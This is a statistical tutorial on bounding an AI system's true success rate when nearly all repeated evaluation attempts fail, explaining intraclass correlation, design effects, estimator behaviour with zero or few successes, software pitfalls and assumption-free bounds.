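# Estimating Intraclass Correlation When Almost Every AI Evaluation Attempt Fails

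## Repeated failed attempts and the correlation between them

An AI evaluation gives a system a set of tasks and scores each attempt as a pass or a failure. Language models choose their output partly at random, so the same system can fail a task once and pass it the next time. Evaluators therefore often run each task several times. Every attempt may fail when the tasks are very hard or test for dangerous abilities that a developer hopes the system lacks. The evaluator then wants to know how high the system's true chance of success could still be, which depends on how strongly the outcomes of attempts at the same task are correlated.

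Suppose an evaluator draws k = 20 tasks from a larger population and lets a system attempt each one m = 10 times. All 200 attempts fail.

Some real evaluations produce all-zero records. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calls such a record a "clean sheet" and reanalyses one from the tests of dangerous capabilities that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024. Those tests split the task "Implement paper" into four milestones and started each model ten times at each milestone. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all forty unguided runs.

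A later model can succeed where earlier ones always failed. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that it estimates would take a human 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May 2026, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported 6 successes in 10 attempts on the same attack, and 3 in 10 on a second one that no model had solved before. A system with a 30% chance of completing a task would fail ten times in a row only about 3% of the time, so ten failures are good evidence about that task but much weaker evidence about tasks the evaluator did not sample.

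### The bound if all attempts were independent

Suppose first that the 200 attempts had nothing to do with one another and that each succeeded with the same probability π. The chance of n failures in a row is (1−π)ⁿ. A one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of π at which this chance drops to 5%, since any higher success rate would produce an all-zero record less than one time in twenty. Solving (1−π)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

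π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which for n = 200 is 1.5%.

The bound is approximately 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, which makes the bound very close to 1 − e^(−3/n), and 1 − e^(−x) is nearly x when x is small. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. For smaller samples, the rule slightly overestimates the bound. At n = 20 it gives 15%, while the exact formula gives 13.9%.

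The usual standard error for a proportion, √(p̂(1−p̂)/n), is useless for error bars here because it is zero when the observed share of successes, p̂, is zero. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) therefore recommends the exact binomial calculation when there are no events or only a few. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same calculation to AI safety tests. If the prompts are treated as independent, no harmful output in 520 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the rate of harmful output.

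### Correlation between attempts at one task

Ten attempts at one task sample only one task from the population of tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as a random sample from a much larger, unseen collection. He warns that pooling all the answers to repeated questions gives a wrong standard error, because answers to the same question are not independent.

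Let p be the per-task success probability, the chance that one attempt at a particular task succeeds. It varies from task to task, and its mean over the whole population of tasks is the success rate π, which the evaluator wants to estimate. Given the task, attempts are assumed to be independent, each succeeding with probability p. This requires every attempt to start fresh with the same set-up.

Evidence that p varies across tasks is easy to find once a system succeeds at anything. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of 25 banking workflow tasks with eight attempts at each, an Opus model passed 6 tasks on every attempt and 8 tasks on none. A single value of p cannot explain both counts. If p were the same for every task, it would need to be about 0.84 for the model to pass all eight attempts on 6 of the 25 tasks, and the model would then fail all eight attempts on only about one task in two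 million.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures this variation. Score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and take two attempts at the same randomly drawn task. Both succeed with probability p² given the task, so over the population their covariance is E[p²] − π², which is the variance of p. Each score taken alone has variance π(1−π). The correlation between the two attempts is therefore

ρ = Var(p) / π(1−π).

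The ICC is 0 when every task has the same success probability p. It is 1 when the system always solves some tasks and never solves the rest, so one attempt at a task is enough to tell which kind it is. The ICC is also the share of the total variance in scores that comes from differences between tasks, which is how *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) defines it for AI agents. That paper adds that the ICC depends on both the spread of difficulty in the task set and how consistently the agent behaves. Two systems can therefore have different ICCs on the same benchmark.

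For pass/fail outcomes, "intraclass correlation" (ICC) can refer to more than one quantity. Eldridge, Ukoumunne and Carlin (2009), in *The Intra‐Cluster Correlation Coefficient in Cluster Randomized Trials*, call the precise definition "somewhat elusive" when data are not normally distributed. Some software reports an ICC on the hidden scale of a logistic regression instead of the proportion scale. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials*, a study of diabetes care in British general practices, computed both and found the logistic version much larger for clinical events. The formulas below use ρ as just defined, on the proportion scale, and substituting a logistic ICC would give wrong answers.

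The ICC's effect on an all-zero record is clearest when the success rate is fixed and only the spread of p changes. Each population of tasks below has a success rate of exactly 2%.

| Population of tasks | ICC | Chance that all 200 attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| every task has p = 2% | 0 | 1.8% |
| one task in ten has p = 20%, the rest p = 0 | 0.18 | 15% |
| one task in fifty has p = 100%, the rest p = 0 | 1 | 67% |

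If a system has a 2% chance of success on every task, it is unlikely to fail all 200 attempts (ten at each of 20 tasks), so the evaluator can reject a 2% success rate at the 95% level. But if the system can solve one task in fifty and no others, the evaluator should expect 200 failures, because the 20 tasks probably include none that it can solve. The nine extra attempts at each task then add no information.

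### Design effect and effective sample size

The same variation makes the measured success rate less precise. The number of passes at one task is a sum of m correlated scores. Its variance is m·π(1−π) from the scores themselves plus m(m−1)·ρπ(1−π) from the pairs, and averaging over k independent tasks gives

Var(measured success rate) = π(1−π)/(km) × [1 + (m−1)ρ].

The fraction in front is the variance that km independent attempts would have, and the factor in square brackets is the design effect. The design effect comes from Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. According to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), Kish defined it as the actual variance divided by the variance under simple random sampling. The derivation works for any distribution of p. A common choice is the beta distribution, which makes the number of passes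 per task beta-binomial. *A new regression model for overdispersed binomial data* arrives at the same factor for that model.

Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = km / [1 + (m−1)ρ].

The effective sample size is the number of independent attempts that would have measured the success rate equally well. With k tasks and an ICC of ρ, it approaches k/ρ as the number of attempts per task, m, grows, but never exceeds it. For 20 tasks and an ICC of 0.3, repeated attempts can never provide more information than 67 independent ones. Miller considers a case where p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, giving an ICC of one third, and finds that resampling can remove at most two thirds of the variance. Adding tasks increases the effective sample size without such a limit. If the evaluator had drawn 200 tasks and tried each once, the design effect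 would be 1 regardless of the ICC.

Medical trials that randomise whole clinics have used the same formula for decades, mostly with tiny ICCs. *The intracluster correlation coefficient in cluster randomisation* (Kerry, 1998) reports an ICC of 0.0036 for cholesterol in one trial and 0.019 for the appropriateness of X-ray referrals in another. Even an ICC of 0.019 nearly doubles the required sample when each clinic contributes 50 referrals, since 1 + 49 × 0.019 = 1.93.

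Repeated runs of language models are far more alike than patients of the same doctor. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured ICCs between 0.59 and 0.95 on a code benchmark. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models judge the same items ten times and found ICCs from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Neither range transfers directly to a record of all failures, because the models in the first study passed some of the problems and those in the second judged answers rather than solving tasks. Still, both ranges make a default ICC near zero hard to defend.

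### The plug-in bound

The simplest way to bring the ICC into the upper bound is to put n_eff where n stood:

π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n_eff).

This is the plug-in bound. It derives from a proposal in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts* to modify the exact binomial interval for survey samples that are not simple random samples. For 20 tasks with 10 failures each, the bound changes with the assumed ICC as follows.

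| Assumed ICC | Design effect | Effective sample size | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 138 | 2.1% |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 54 | 5.4% |
| 0.6 | 6.4 | 31 | 9.1% |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 13.9% |

The data are the same in every row, but the bound varies by a factor of nine. An evaluator who took the X-ray trial's ICC of 0.019 as typical would report a bound of 1.7%, while one who used the range from the code benchmark would report between 9.0% and 13.3%. If a developer has promised extra safeguards once a system might succeed at 5% of such tasks, whether it has to add them depends on which ICC the evaluator assumes.

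The plug-in bound is an approximation. The design effect describes variance, so a binomial formula with a corrected sample size is not guaranteed to give the right probability of seeing no successes. Kaur calls the substitution a "first-order heuristic" and asks evaluators to instead report a bound from a model of the dependence, such as the beta-binomial. Sharper bounds exist, but they also depend on the evaluator's assumptions about how p varies.

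### Claims that need the correlation

The ICC matters for a claim about the population the tasks came from, but not for a claim about the average over these 20 tasks. NIST, the US standards institute, makes this distinction in its 2026 publication AI 800-3, between "generalized accuracy" over a population of similar questions and "benchmark accuracy" on a fixed set, and shows that the two require different methods. Let p₁ to p₂₀ be the success probabilities of the 20 tasks and p̄ their mean. The chance of an all-zero record is the product of the (1−pᵢ)¹⁰. By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, that product is at most (1−p̄)²⁰⁰, with equality only when all the pᵢ are the same. Unequal probabilities therefore make 200 failures less likely for a given mean, and the 1.5% bound holds for p̄ however uneven the tasks are. If p̄ is 2%, an all-zero record occurs 1.8% of the time when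 every task has the same probability, but only 0.6% of the time when one task has p = 40% and the others zero. The bound still assumes that attempts are independent given the task. A broken tool in the test environment that makes every attempt fail would violate this assumption, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues list such a shared cause among the limits of their own certificates.

Most readers of an evaluation care about the whole population of tasks, so a system's skill at 20 particular simulated break-ins matters to them only as a sign of what it could do elsewhere.

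### Why the record cannot supply the missing number

Estimating an ICC requires some successful attempts. The evaluator compares how much the pass counts differ between tasks with how much they would differ by chance, and when every count is zero, the counts don't differ at all. In the formula for ρ, the estimates of Var(p) and π(1−π) are then both zero, so their ratio is undefined. With one or two successes, the ratio is defined but nearly useless.

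When successes are plentiful, the evaluator hardly needs the ICC. For repeated answers, Miller recommends averaging the scores for each question and computing the standard error across those averages, which already reflect any correlation among the answers. This method doesn't work when all the averages are zero, and the bound then depends on an ICC from another source. Software can hide this problem, because at least one published routine for the survey interval resets the effective sample size to the full number of observations whenever the observed proportion is zero. In the example, that gives the 1.5% row, the most optimistic of the five.

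Under Kaur's reporting template, evaluators give an ICC "estimated from the run, or an upper bound". An all-zero run yields no estimate, and the only upper bound that holds without further information is 1, which leads to 13.9%. To justify a smaller value, the evaluator needs data from other evaluations, which often don't report enough. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts but reported only that four prompts had drawn a harmful response, so readers can't calculate the rate per response. In 1998, Kerry described the same shortage in medical trials and relayed a suggestion from the statistician Allan Donner that researchers publish the event rate in every cluster so that later studies can use it.

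## What zero, one or two successes reveal about the correlation

Statisticians have proposed many ways to estimate an ICC from pass/fail data. *Estimating intraclass correlation for binary data* (Ridout, 1999) reviews many of them and compares them in a large simulation. The manual for *ICCbin*, a package for the statistical language R, lists 16 (R-universe, 2026). Three are enough to show what happens when successes are rare: the analysis-of-variance (ANOVA) estimator, the Fleiss–Cuzick estimator and maximum likelihood under the beta-binomial model. All three need only the number of successes at each task. Let xᵢ be that number for task i and s the total over all k tasks.

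### Two estimators and their formulas

The ANOVA estimator compares the variation between tasks with the variation within them. With m attempts at every task, the version that appears in Saha, Miller and Wang (2015), in *A Comparison of Some Approximate Confidence Intervals for a Single Proportion*, becomes

BMS = [Σxᵢ²/m − s²/(km)] / (k−1)

WMS = [s − Σxᵢ²/m] / (k(m−1))

ρ̂ = (BMS − WMS) / (BMS + (m−1)·WMS).

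BMS, the between-task mean square, is large when some tasks have many more successes than others. WMS, the within-task mean square, is large when attempts at the same task often have different outcomes. The estimate is therefore near 0 when all tasks are equally hard, and exactly 1 when some tasks have only successes and the rest have only failures.

Statisticians designed this method for continuous measurements, but it works for passes and failures without any assumption about how p varies across tasks. For the same reason, *Sibling Models, Categorical Outcomes, and the Intra-Class Correlation* (2020) recommends using an ICC from a linear model for yes/no outcomes rather than one from a logistic model.

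The Fleiss–Cuzick estimator starts from the disagreement within tasks. With π̂ = s/(km) for the observed success rate, it is

ρ̂ = 1 − [Σxᵢ(m−xᵢ)/m] / [k(m−1)·π̂(1−π̂)].

The numerator of the fraction measures how mixed the outcomes are within tasks. The denominator is roughly the value the numerator would have if the chance of success were the same for every task.

### The pass rate among siblings

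Both formulas become much easier to read in terms of siblings, meaning the other attempts at the same task. Suppose one attempt has succeeded. The chance that a given sibling also succeeds is E[p²]/E[p]. Since E[p²] = π² + ρπ(1−π), this chance equals π + ρ(1−π). Solving for the ICC gives

ρ = (sibling pass rate − π) / (1−π).

When π is small, the ICC is therefore roughly the chance that the system succeeds on another attempt at a task, given that one attempt has succeeded.

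Each success has m−1 siblings, so the observed sibling pass rate is

T = Σxᵢ(xᵢ−1) / [(m−1)s].

Putting T into the Fleiss–Cuzick formula turns it into (T − π̂)/(1 − π̂), which is the equation for ρ with observed rates in place of the true ones. The ANOVA estimator has the same form but a slightly different comparison. For each success, take the pass rate among the (k−1)m attempts at all the other tasks, and average over successes:

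B = (s² − Σxᵢ²) / [(k−1)m·s].

Substituting T and B into the two mean squares gives BMS − WMS = s(T−B)/k and BMS + (m−1)·WMS = s(1−B)/k. The ANOVA estimate is their ratio, (T−B)/(1−B), so it measures how much more often the siblings of a success succeeded than attempts at other tasks did.

### The estimates for 20 tasks with 10 attempts each

The table shows the results of both formulas for records with 20 tasks and 10 attempts per task. The last column gives the beta-binomial maximum likelihood estimate, restricted to values between 0 and 1.

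| Successes in 200 attempts | Siblings that passed | ANOVA | Fleiss–Cuzick | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | no successes, so no siblings | 0/0 | 0/0 | every value fits equally well |
| one | 0 of 9 | 0 | −0.005 | 0 |
| two, in different tasks | 0 of 18 | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0 |
| two, in the same task | 2 of 18 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| five, all in one task | 20 of 45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
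| ten, all in one task | 90 of 90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With no successes, every sum in both formulas is 0, so both reduce to 0/0. Rearranging the formulas would not help, because the sibling pass rate is an average over successes and there are none to average over.

A single success gives an ANOVA estimate of 0, whatever the number of tasks or attempts. Here Σxᵢ² = s = 1, so both mean squares equal 1/(km) and cancel. The success rate is 0 both among the other attempts at the same task and among attempts at other tasks. The Fleiss–Cuzick estimate is −1/(km−1), slightly below 0, because its comparison rate π̂ includes the success itself.

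Two successes in different tasks leave the sibling pass rate at 0, but each success has one other success among the 190 attempts at other tasks. This makes B = 1/190 and the ANOVA estimate −1/189, or in general −1/(m(k−1)−1). When each task has its own success probability, the true ICC is a variance divided by a positive number and can't be negative, so the minus sign is due to sampling error.

If both successes fall in the same task, each has one successful sibling out of nine, while B is 0, so the estimate is 1/(m−1), or 0.11. With s successes in one task, each has s−1 successful siblings out of m−1, so the ANOVA estimate is (s−1)/(m−1). The design effect, 1 + (m−1)ρ, is then exactly s. Five successes in one task therefore reduce the 200 attempts to an effective sample of 40, and provide about as much information as one success in 40 independent attempts.

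These estimates change sharply when a single outcome changes. With two successes, the estimated design effect is 2 if both fall in the same task and slightly below 1 if they fall in different tasks.

### The likelihood when every attempt fails

Maximum likelihood chooses the values of π and ρ that make the observed record most probable. It requires a full model of how p varies, here the beta-binomial. Martin, Witten and Willis (2019), in *Modeling microbial abundances and dysbiosis with beta-binomial regression*, use it to count microbes in soil samples, where the ICC describes how alike the organisms in one sample are. For equal numbers of attempts the log-likelihood is, apart from a constant,

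ℓ(π, ρ) = Σᵢ [ Σ₍r<xᵢ₎ ln((1−ρ)π + rρ) + Σ₍r<m−xᵢ₎ ln((1−ρ)(1−π) + rρ) − Σ₍r<m₎ ln(1−ρ+rρ) ],

where each inner sum starts at r = 0. The first inner sum covers the successes at a task and the second covers the failures.

When every xᵢ is 0, the first inner sum disappears. The chance that all m attempts at one task fail is then the product, over r from 0 to m−1, of

1 − π(1−ρ)/(1−ρ+rρ).

At π = 0 every factor is 1, so an all-zero record has probability 1, the maximum possible, whatever the ICC. The profile likelihood, which is the highest likelihood achievable at each ICC, is therefore flat from ICC = 0 to ICC = 1, and the confidence interval for the ICC covers that whole range.

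If π is instead fixed above 0, a higher ICC makes an all-zero record more likely, as in the earlier populations with a 2% success rate. In the formula, every factor after the first grows with ρ, because (1−ρ)/(1−ρ+rρ) shrinks. For π = 2%, the chance that all 200 attempts fail is 18% at an ICC of 0.3 and 38% at 0.6. If an evaluator knew that the success rate was 2%, an all-zero record would therefore be evidence for a high ICC. Without that knowledge, the evaluator learns nothing about the ICC, because a success rate of 0 explains the record perfectly. The record only makes the combination of a high success rate and a low ICC implausible.

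### What one success adds

If one of a task's ten attempts succeeds and the other nine fail, the ICC cannot be 1, because at that value all ten would have succeeded. How much more this result rules out depends on how often a task with at least one success has exactly one.

Under the beta-binomial model this share has a simple form when successes are rare. Let θ = ρ/(1−ρ), and let A be the sum of 1/(1+rθ) for r from 0 to m−1. The chance of at least one success at a task is then about πA, and the chance of exactly one is about πm/(1+(m−1)θ). Dividing the second by the first gives

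f(ρ) = m / [(1+(m−1)θ)·A].

For ten attempts, f falls from 1 at an ICC of 0 to 0.48 at 0.3, 0.28 at 0.6 and 0 at 1. With many tasks, the profile likelihood for a record with one success is proportional to f. The likelihood is therefore highest at an ICC of 0, which is the maximum likelihood estimate in the table, but it falls slowly as the ICC rises.

The usual 95% profile interval keeps every ICC whose likelihood is at least 14.7% of the maximum. This cut-off is e^(−3.84/2), where 3.84 is the 95% point of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The function f reaches that level at an ICC of 0.83, and the full calculation for 20 tasks also gives 0.83.

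Even this limit is too low, because the chi-squared cut-off is a large-sample approximation and the record has only one success. At an ICC of 0.83, about 15% of the tasks with any success would have exactly one, so this result would not be rare. A direct one-sided 95% limit is the ICC at which f falls to 5%, which is 0.95. At that ICC, the effective sample size is 21, compared with 200 at the estimated ICC of 0.

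A second success in a different task would lower the direct limit to 0.71, because both tasks would then have to show exactly one success, so f² would have to be at least 5%. Two successes in the same task barely constrain the ICC. With 20 tasks, the 95% profile interval runs from 0 to about 0.94. The data also barely distinguish between the table's estimates of 0.11 and 0.20 for that record. Among tasks with any success, about 20% have exactly two if the ICC is 0.11, and 21% if it is 0.20. Rerunning the task that produced a success would narrow the range by adding attempts to compare with that success.

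All these limits also depend on the beta distribution. Consider a population in which the system always solves one task in a hundred and has a 0.5% chance on each attempt at any other task. The success rate is 1.5% and the ICC is 0.67. With 20 tasks and 10 attempts at each, the evaluator sees exactly one success 30% of the time. The sample probably contains none of the tasks the system always solves, and the one success comes from a lucky attempt at a hard task. If instead every task has a 0.5% chance of success on each attempt, the ICC is 0 and the evaluator sees exactly one success 37% of the time. An evaluator who sees one success can hardly tell these two populations apart, and the ANOVA estimate is 0 in both cases.

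An estimate of 0 should not be read as evidence of independence, mainly because the nine failed siblings come from one task, and the evaluator may not have drawn any of the tasks that make the ICC high.

Estimates of zero are also common when the true ICC is high and the beta-binomial model is correct. With a success rate of 0.5% and an ICC of 0.3, 65% of evaluations with 20 tasks and 10 attempts per task contain no success and give no estimate. Another 13% contain a single success and give an ANOVA estimate of exactly 0. In a further 1%, several successes fall in separate tasks and the estimate is negative. Among the evaluations that give an estimate, 42% therefore have one at or below 0. With a true ICC of 0.6, the share is 26%.

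### Simulation studies of rare outcomes

Medical statisticians have tested ICC estimators on simulated data, though mostly with more successes than an AI evaluation produces when almost every attempt fails. They found that the estimators already have problems with well over two successes.

Pagel, Prost and colleagues (2011), in *Intracluster correlation coefficients and coefficients of variation for perinatal outcomes*, simulated deaths in village clusters with no intracluster correlation. They set maternal mortality at 300 deaths per 100,000 births and ran each set-up 500 times. They measured the variation between clusters with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the clusters' true rates divided by their mean. Its true value in these simulations was 0. With 32 clusters of 200 births, the average estimate was 0.23, and a quarter of the runs gave 0.44 or more.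 For newborn deaths, which were 13 times as common, the average estimate was 0.07.

A coefficient of variation of 0.44 at this death rate corresponds to an ICC of only about 0.0006. In a cluster of 200 births, that raises the design effect to 1.12, so the false correlation would matter little there. The simulation is more useful for showing what reduced the error. Increasing the births per cluster from 200 to 3,200 cut the average estimate from 0.23 to 0.06. Increasing the number of clusters from 16 to 128, at 400 births each, cut it only from 0.23 to 0.15. Running more attempts at each task would likewise group each success with more attempts at the same task.

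Such estimates are fragile in the real trials in the same paper. One of the Malawian trials recorded 42 maternal deaths among 12,499 births, and two standard calculations gave ICCs of 0.00031 and 0.00333 for that outcome, a tenfold difference. Pagel and colleagues found that a single maternal death could shift an estimate substantially, and they advise planners of future trials to use a range of ICCs.

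When the true ICC is above 0, small samples can bias estimates downwards. Bakbergenuly and Kulinskaya (2017), in *Beta‐binomial model for meta‐analysis of odds ratios*, tested five estimators on simulated medical studies, each comparing a treatment group with a control group. They varied the ICC from 0 to 0.3 and the number of studies from 5 to 80, and ran each combination 10,000 times. When the control group's event rate was 10%, the estimates were too low, and the bias grew with the true ICC. For larger studies, they judged the bias of their best estimator acceptable only when the ICC was below 0.1. Bias and interval coverage (how often the intervals contained the true value) both improved as event rates moved away from 0 and 1. Their estimators use odds ratios between two groups, so the size of the bias doesn't carry over to the ANOVA formula. They also didn't test ICCs of 0.5 and above,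 which repeated runs of language models have shown.

A low event rate alone causes little bias if the sample is very large. In *Design and analysis of trials with a partially nested design*, the largest error in such samples was 0.0065, which occurred with a true ICC of 0.1, an event rate of 5% and clusters of five. An evaluator with 20 tasks has far too small a sample to rely on this result.

Confidence intervals for the ICC have the same weakness. Shan (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Intervals for the Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Clustered Binary Data*, reports that the standard large-sample intervals often have unsatisfactory coverage when the sample is small or medium-sized, or when the correlation or the event rate is near its boundary. Shan instead uses simulation to compute more accurate intervals. The version based on Zou and Donner's interval performs best near the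 boundaries, while the version based on Fleiss and Cuzick's is often shorter elsewhere. A record with one success has a small sample and an event rate near 0, and its ICC may be near either boundary, so all of these conditions can occur together.

These designs all average well over one success per data set. Saha and colleagues compared 15 intervals for the success rate, at rates as low as 5%. Their smallest set-up had 133 observations in 19 clusters, which gives about seven successes on average at that rate. Chakraborty, Solomon and Anstrom (2021), in *A method to estimate intra-cluster correlation for clustered categorical data*, found that their resampling estimator performed well with moderate to large numbers of clusters. Their smallest set-up had ten clusters of ten, and their rarest outcome had a rate of 15%, which gives 15 occurrences on average. Good results under those conditions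 don't show that a method works for a record with one or two successes. For such records, the exact calculations above are more informative than any published simulation.

### Warning signs in software output

When the data contain few or no successes, an ICC routine may return a missing value, zero or a plausible number, and only the missing value makes the problem obvious.

An ICC estimate can be missing for two reasons. With no successes, a direct calculation in R returns NaN ("not a number") because the formula is 0/0. The resampling estimator of Chakraborty and colleagues also fails, because it divides by the success rate times the failure rate. The ICCbin package also returns a missing value, with a warning, when an estimate falls outside the range from 0 to 1. With one success, the ANOVA estimate is therefore 0 and the Fleiss–Cuzick estimate is missing. With two successes in different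 tasks, both estimates are missing. An evaluator who averages ICCs over several benchmarks and drops the missing ones therefore discards the negative estimates, which biases the average upwards.

Truncation, or setting negative values to 0, also hides sampling error. Pagel and colleagues and Chakraborty and colleagues truncated negative lower confidence limits, which is reasonable because a negative ICC makes no sense in their settings. Bakbergenuly and Kulinskaya mention the same option for point estimates. A reader who sees a truncated ICC of 0 can't tell whether the calculation gave exactly 0, a small negative number or a large one. Saha and colleagues instead allowed negative estimates in their simulations if they were above −1/(n−1), where n is the size of the largest cluster. A negative estimate is plainly a product of noise, but printing it as "0.00000" makes it look like a precise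 measurement. Pagel and colleagues' tables contain several estimates of 0.00000. The one for stillbirths in Bangladesh had an upper limit of 0.00062 under one method and 0.00224 under another.

With one success, the beta-binomial likelihood is highest at an ICC of 0, the edge of the permitted range. Many programs fit the logarithm of ρ/(1−ρ), which has no finite value there, so the search moves towards minus infinity and stops at a tiny ICC with a very large standard error. Mixed-model programs may instead report a "singular fit", which means they estimated the variance between tasks as 0. With no successes, the likelihood approaches its maximum as π approaches 0, whatever the ICC, so the reported ICC depends on where the search began. Martin and colleagues start their search from several points and keep the fit with the highest likelihood. If an evaluator does this with an all-zero record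 and gets equally good fits with different ICCs, the likelihood is flat.

A program may also print 0 as a placeholder. In Martin and colleagues' model, one parameter goes to minus infinity when a microbe is entirely absent from one of two groups of samples. A likelihood-ratio test can still compare the average abundance in the two groups, but it can't usefully test whether their correlations differ. In this situation, their software returns 0 for the Wald statistic, which is an estimate divided by its standard error, to signal that the Wald test is uninformative. A user who doesn't know this might conclude that the correlations are equal.

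The bootstrap, a common way to get a confidence interval without a formula, fails less visibly. Lesnoff and Lancelot's documentation for *iccbin*, in another R package, includes example code that draws clusters at random with replacement, recalculates the ANOVA estimate and repeats this 500 times. With 20 tasks and one success among them, 36% of the draws leave out the successful task, and the estimate is 0/0. In the rest, that task appears once or several times, always with the same nine failed attempts. One copy gives an estimate of 0, and two copies give −1/189. After negative estimates are truncated to 0, every defined estimate is 0, so the "95% interval" runs from 0 to 0.

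When two successes occur in the same task, the bootstrap estimates look more credible. About 97% of the usable ones fall between 0.09 and 0.11, because the sibling pass rate is 1/9 in every draw that includes the task, however many copies of the task the draw contains. The bootstrap resamples only the recorded tasks, so it treats the one observed sibling pass rate as if it applied to every task the system can ever solve. But the profile likelihood for the same record allows any ICC from 0 to about 0.94.

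## Upper bounds on the success rate when the correlation is unknown

An evaluator with no successes cannot estimate the ICC, and one with a single success can rule out only values above about 0.95. An upper bound on the success rate must therefore either hold for every possible ICC or rely on an upper limit on the ICC from another source.

### A bound that assumes nothing about the ICC

If all ten attempts at a task fail, the first attempt must have failed. The first attempt at a randomly drawn task fails with probability 1−π, so the chance that all m attempts fail can't be higher than that. The same result follows from p, since (1−p)ᵐ is at most 1−p for every p between 0 and 1:

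E[(1−p)ᵐ] ≤ E[1−p] = 1−π.

Over k independently drawn tasks, an all-zero record has a probability of at most (1−π)ᵏ. The upper bound is the success rate at which this falls to 5%:

π = 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

For 20 tasks the upper bound is 13.9%, the same as the plug-in bound at an ICC of 1. No smaller upper bound would hold for every population, because the inequality becomes an equality when the system always solves some tasks and never solves the others.

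The tasks themselves must still be independent of one another. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, applies the same formula to robots that never fail in testing and bounds the failure rate at 13.9% after 20 trials and 5.8% after 50. It also warns that shared set-ups, shared operators or continuous operation may make robot trials correlated. Benchmarks have a similar problem because, as Kaur points out, their authors often write many prompts from a modest number of templates. If the 20 tasks were really four variants each of five templates, the evaluator should count templates instead of tasks, and the bound would rise to 1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 45%. Kaur likewise counts a hundred probes from a human red-teaming expert as one trial when the expert chooses each probe in light of the last reply.

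Repeated attempts at the same tasks do not lower this bound, since a single failure at each of the 20 tasks would also give 13.9%. Only more tasks can lower it. A bound of 5% requires 59 tasks without a success, and a bound of 1% requires 299.

### Records with a few successes

Let q be the chance that at least one of the m attempts at a randomly drawn task succeeds. The number of tasks with at least one success then follows a binomial distribution with k trials and probability q, whatever the ICC. The evaluator can therefore apply the exact binomial limit to tasks instead of attempts. With one successful task out of 20, the upper limit on q solves

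(1−q)²⁰ + 20q(1−q)¹⁹ = 0.05,

which gives 21.6%. With two successful tasks it is 28.3%. An upper limit on q is also an upper limit on π, because a system that succeeds on its first attempt has succeeded at least once, so π can't exceed q.

Many AI benchmarks already report an estimate of q as pass@k, where k is the number of attempts rather than the number of tasks. In *Bank-World*, pass@8 is the share of tasks with at least one full pass in eight attempts. The Opus model passed 17 of the 25 tasks at least once, so its pass@8 was 68%. It passed six of those tasks on all eight attempts and the other 11 between one and seven times, so its average success rate was between 30% and 63%.

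The two quantities are linked by a simple identity,

π = q × c,

where c is the average share of attempts that succeed at a task with at least one success. An all-zero record over 20 tasks limits q to 13.9%. The assumption-free bound then sets c to 1, as if the system solved a task on every attempt whenever it solved it at all. The Opus model's 11 mixed tasks show that real systems can be far less consistent. Any justified limit on c lowers the bound on π, and a cap on the ICC provides one.

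When there are a few successes, the evaluator can also avoid the gap between q and π by using only the first attempt at each task. These are 20 independent trials that each succeed with probability π, so the binomial limit applies directly. If the only success in a record came on the seventh attempt at a task, all the first attempts failed and the bound is 13.9% instead of 21.6%. The bound is valid only if the evaluator commits to this rule before seeing the results, rather than choosing the attempt that gives the smallest upper bound. The rule also makes the bound depend on the arbitrary order of the attempts, which may be hard to defend to a reader who knows that the system succeeded once.

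Both figures apply to the population of tasks. To bound only the average over these 20 tasks, the evaluator can use all 200 attempts as the sample size. *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability* (2022) studies independent trials with unequal success probabilities and supports using binomial limits for their average. One success in 200 attempts gives a limit of 2.3% for that average, about a ninth of the limit for the population.

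### The sharp bound when the ICC has a cap

Suppose the evaluator has reason to believe the ICC is at most ρ, perhaps from results on easier tasks or earlier models. The upper bound on the success rate must then hold for every population of tasks with an ICC of ρ or less. To find this bound, the evaluator needs to identify which of these populations is most likely to produce only failures at a given success rate.

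That population has only two types of task. Some have p = 0, and the rest have

p* = π + ρ(1−π).

This is the sibling pass rate at an ICC of ρ. The solvable tasks make up a share π/p* of the population, which gives a success rate of π and an ICC of exactly ρ. The chance that one task shows no success is

1 − (π/p*) × [1 − (1−p*)ᵐ].

The proof that no other population does worse uses the parabola that equals 1 at p = 0 and touches the curve (1−p)ᵐ at p*. The parabola minus the curve equals p(p−p*)² times a factor that is never negative, so the parabola never falls below the curve. Its average over a population is therefore at least E[(1−p)ᵐ], the chance that one task shows no success. That average depends only on the means of p and p², and it rises with the mean of p² because the parabola bends upwards. The cap on the ICC limits the mean of p² to πp*. In the population with two types of task,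 the mean of p² is exactly at this limit and every task sits where the parabola and the curve meet, so no population within the cap can have a higher chance of showing no success on a task.

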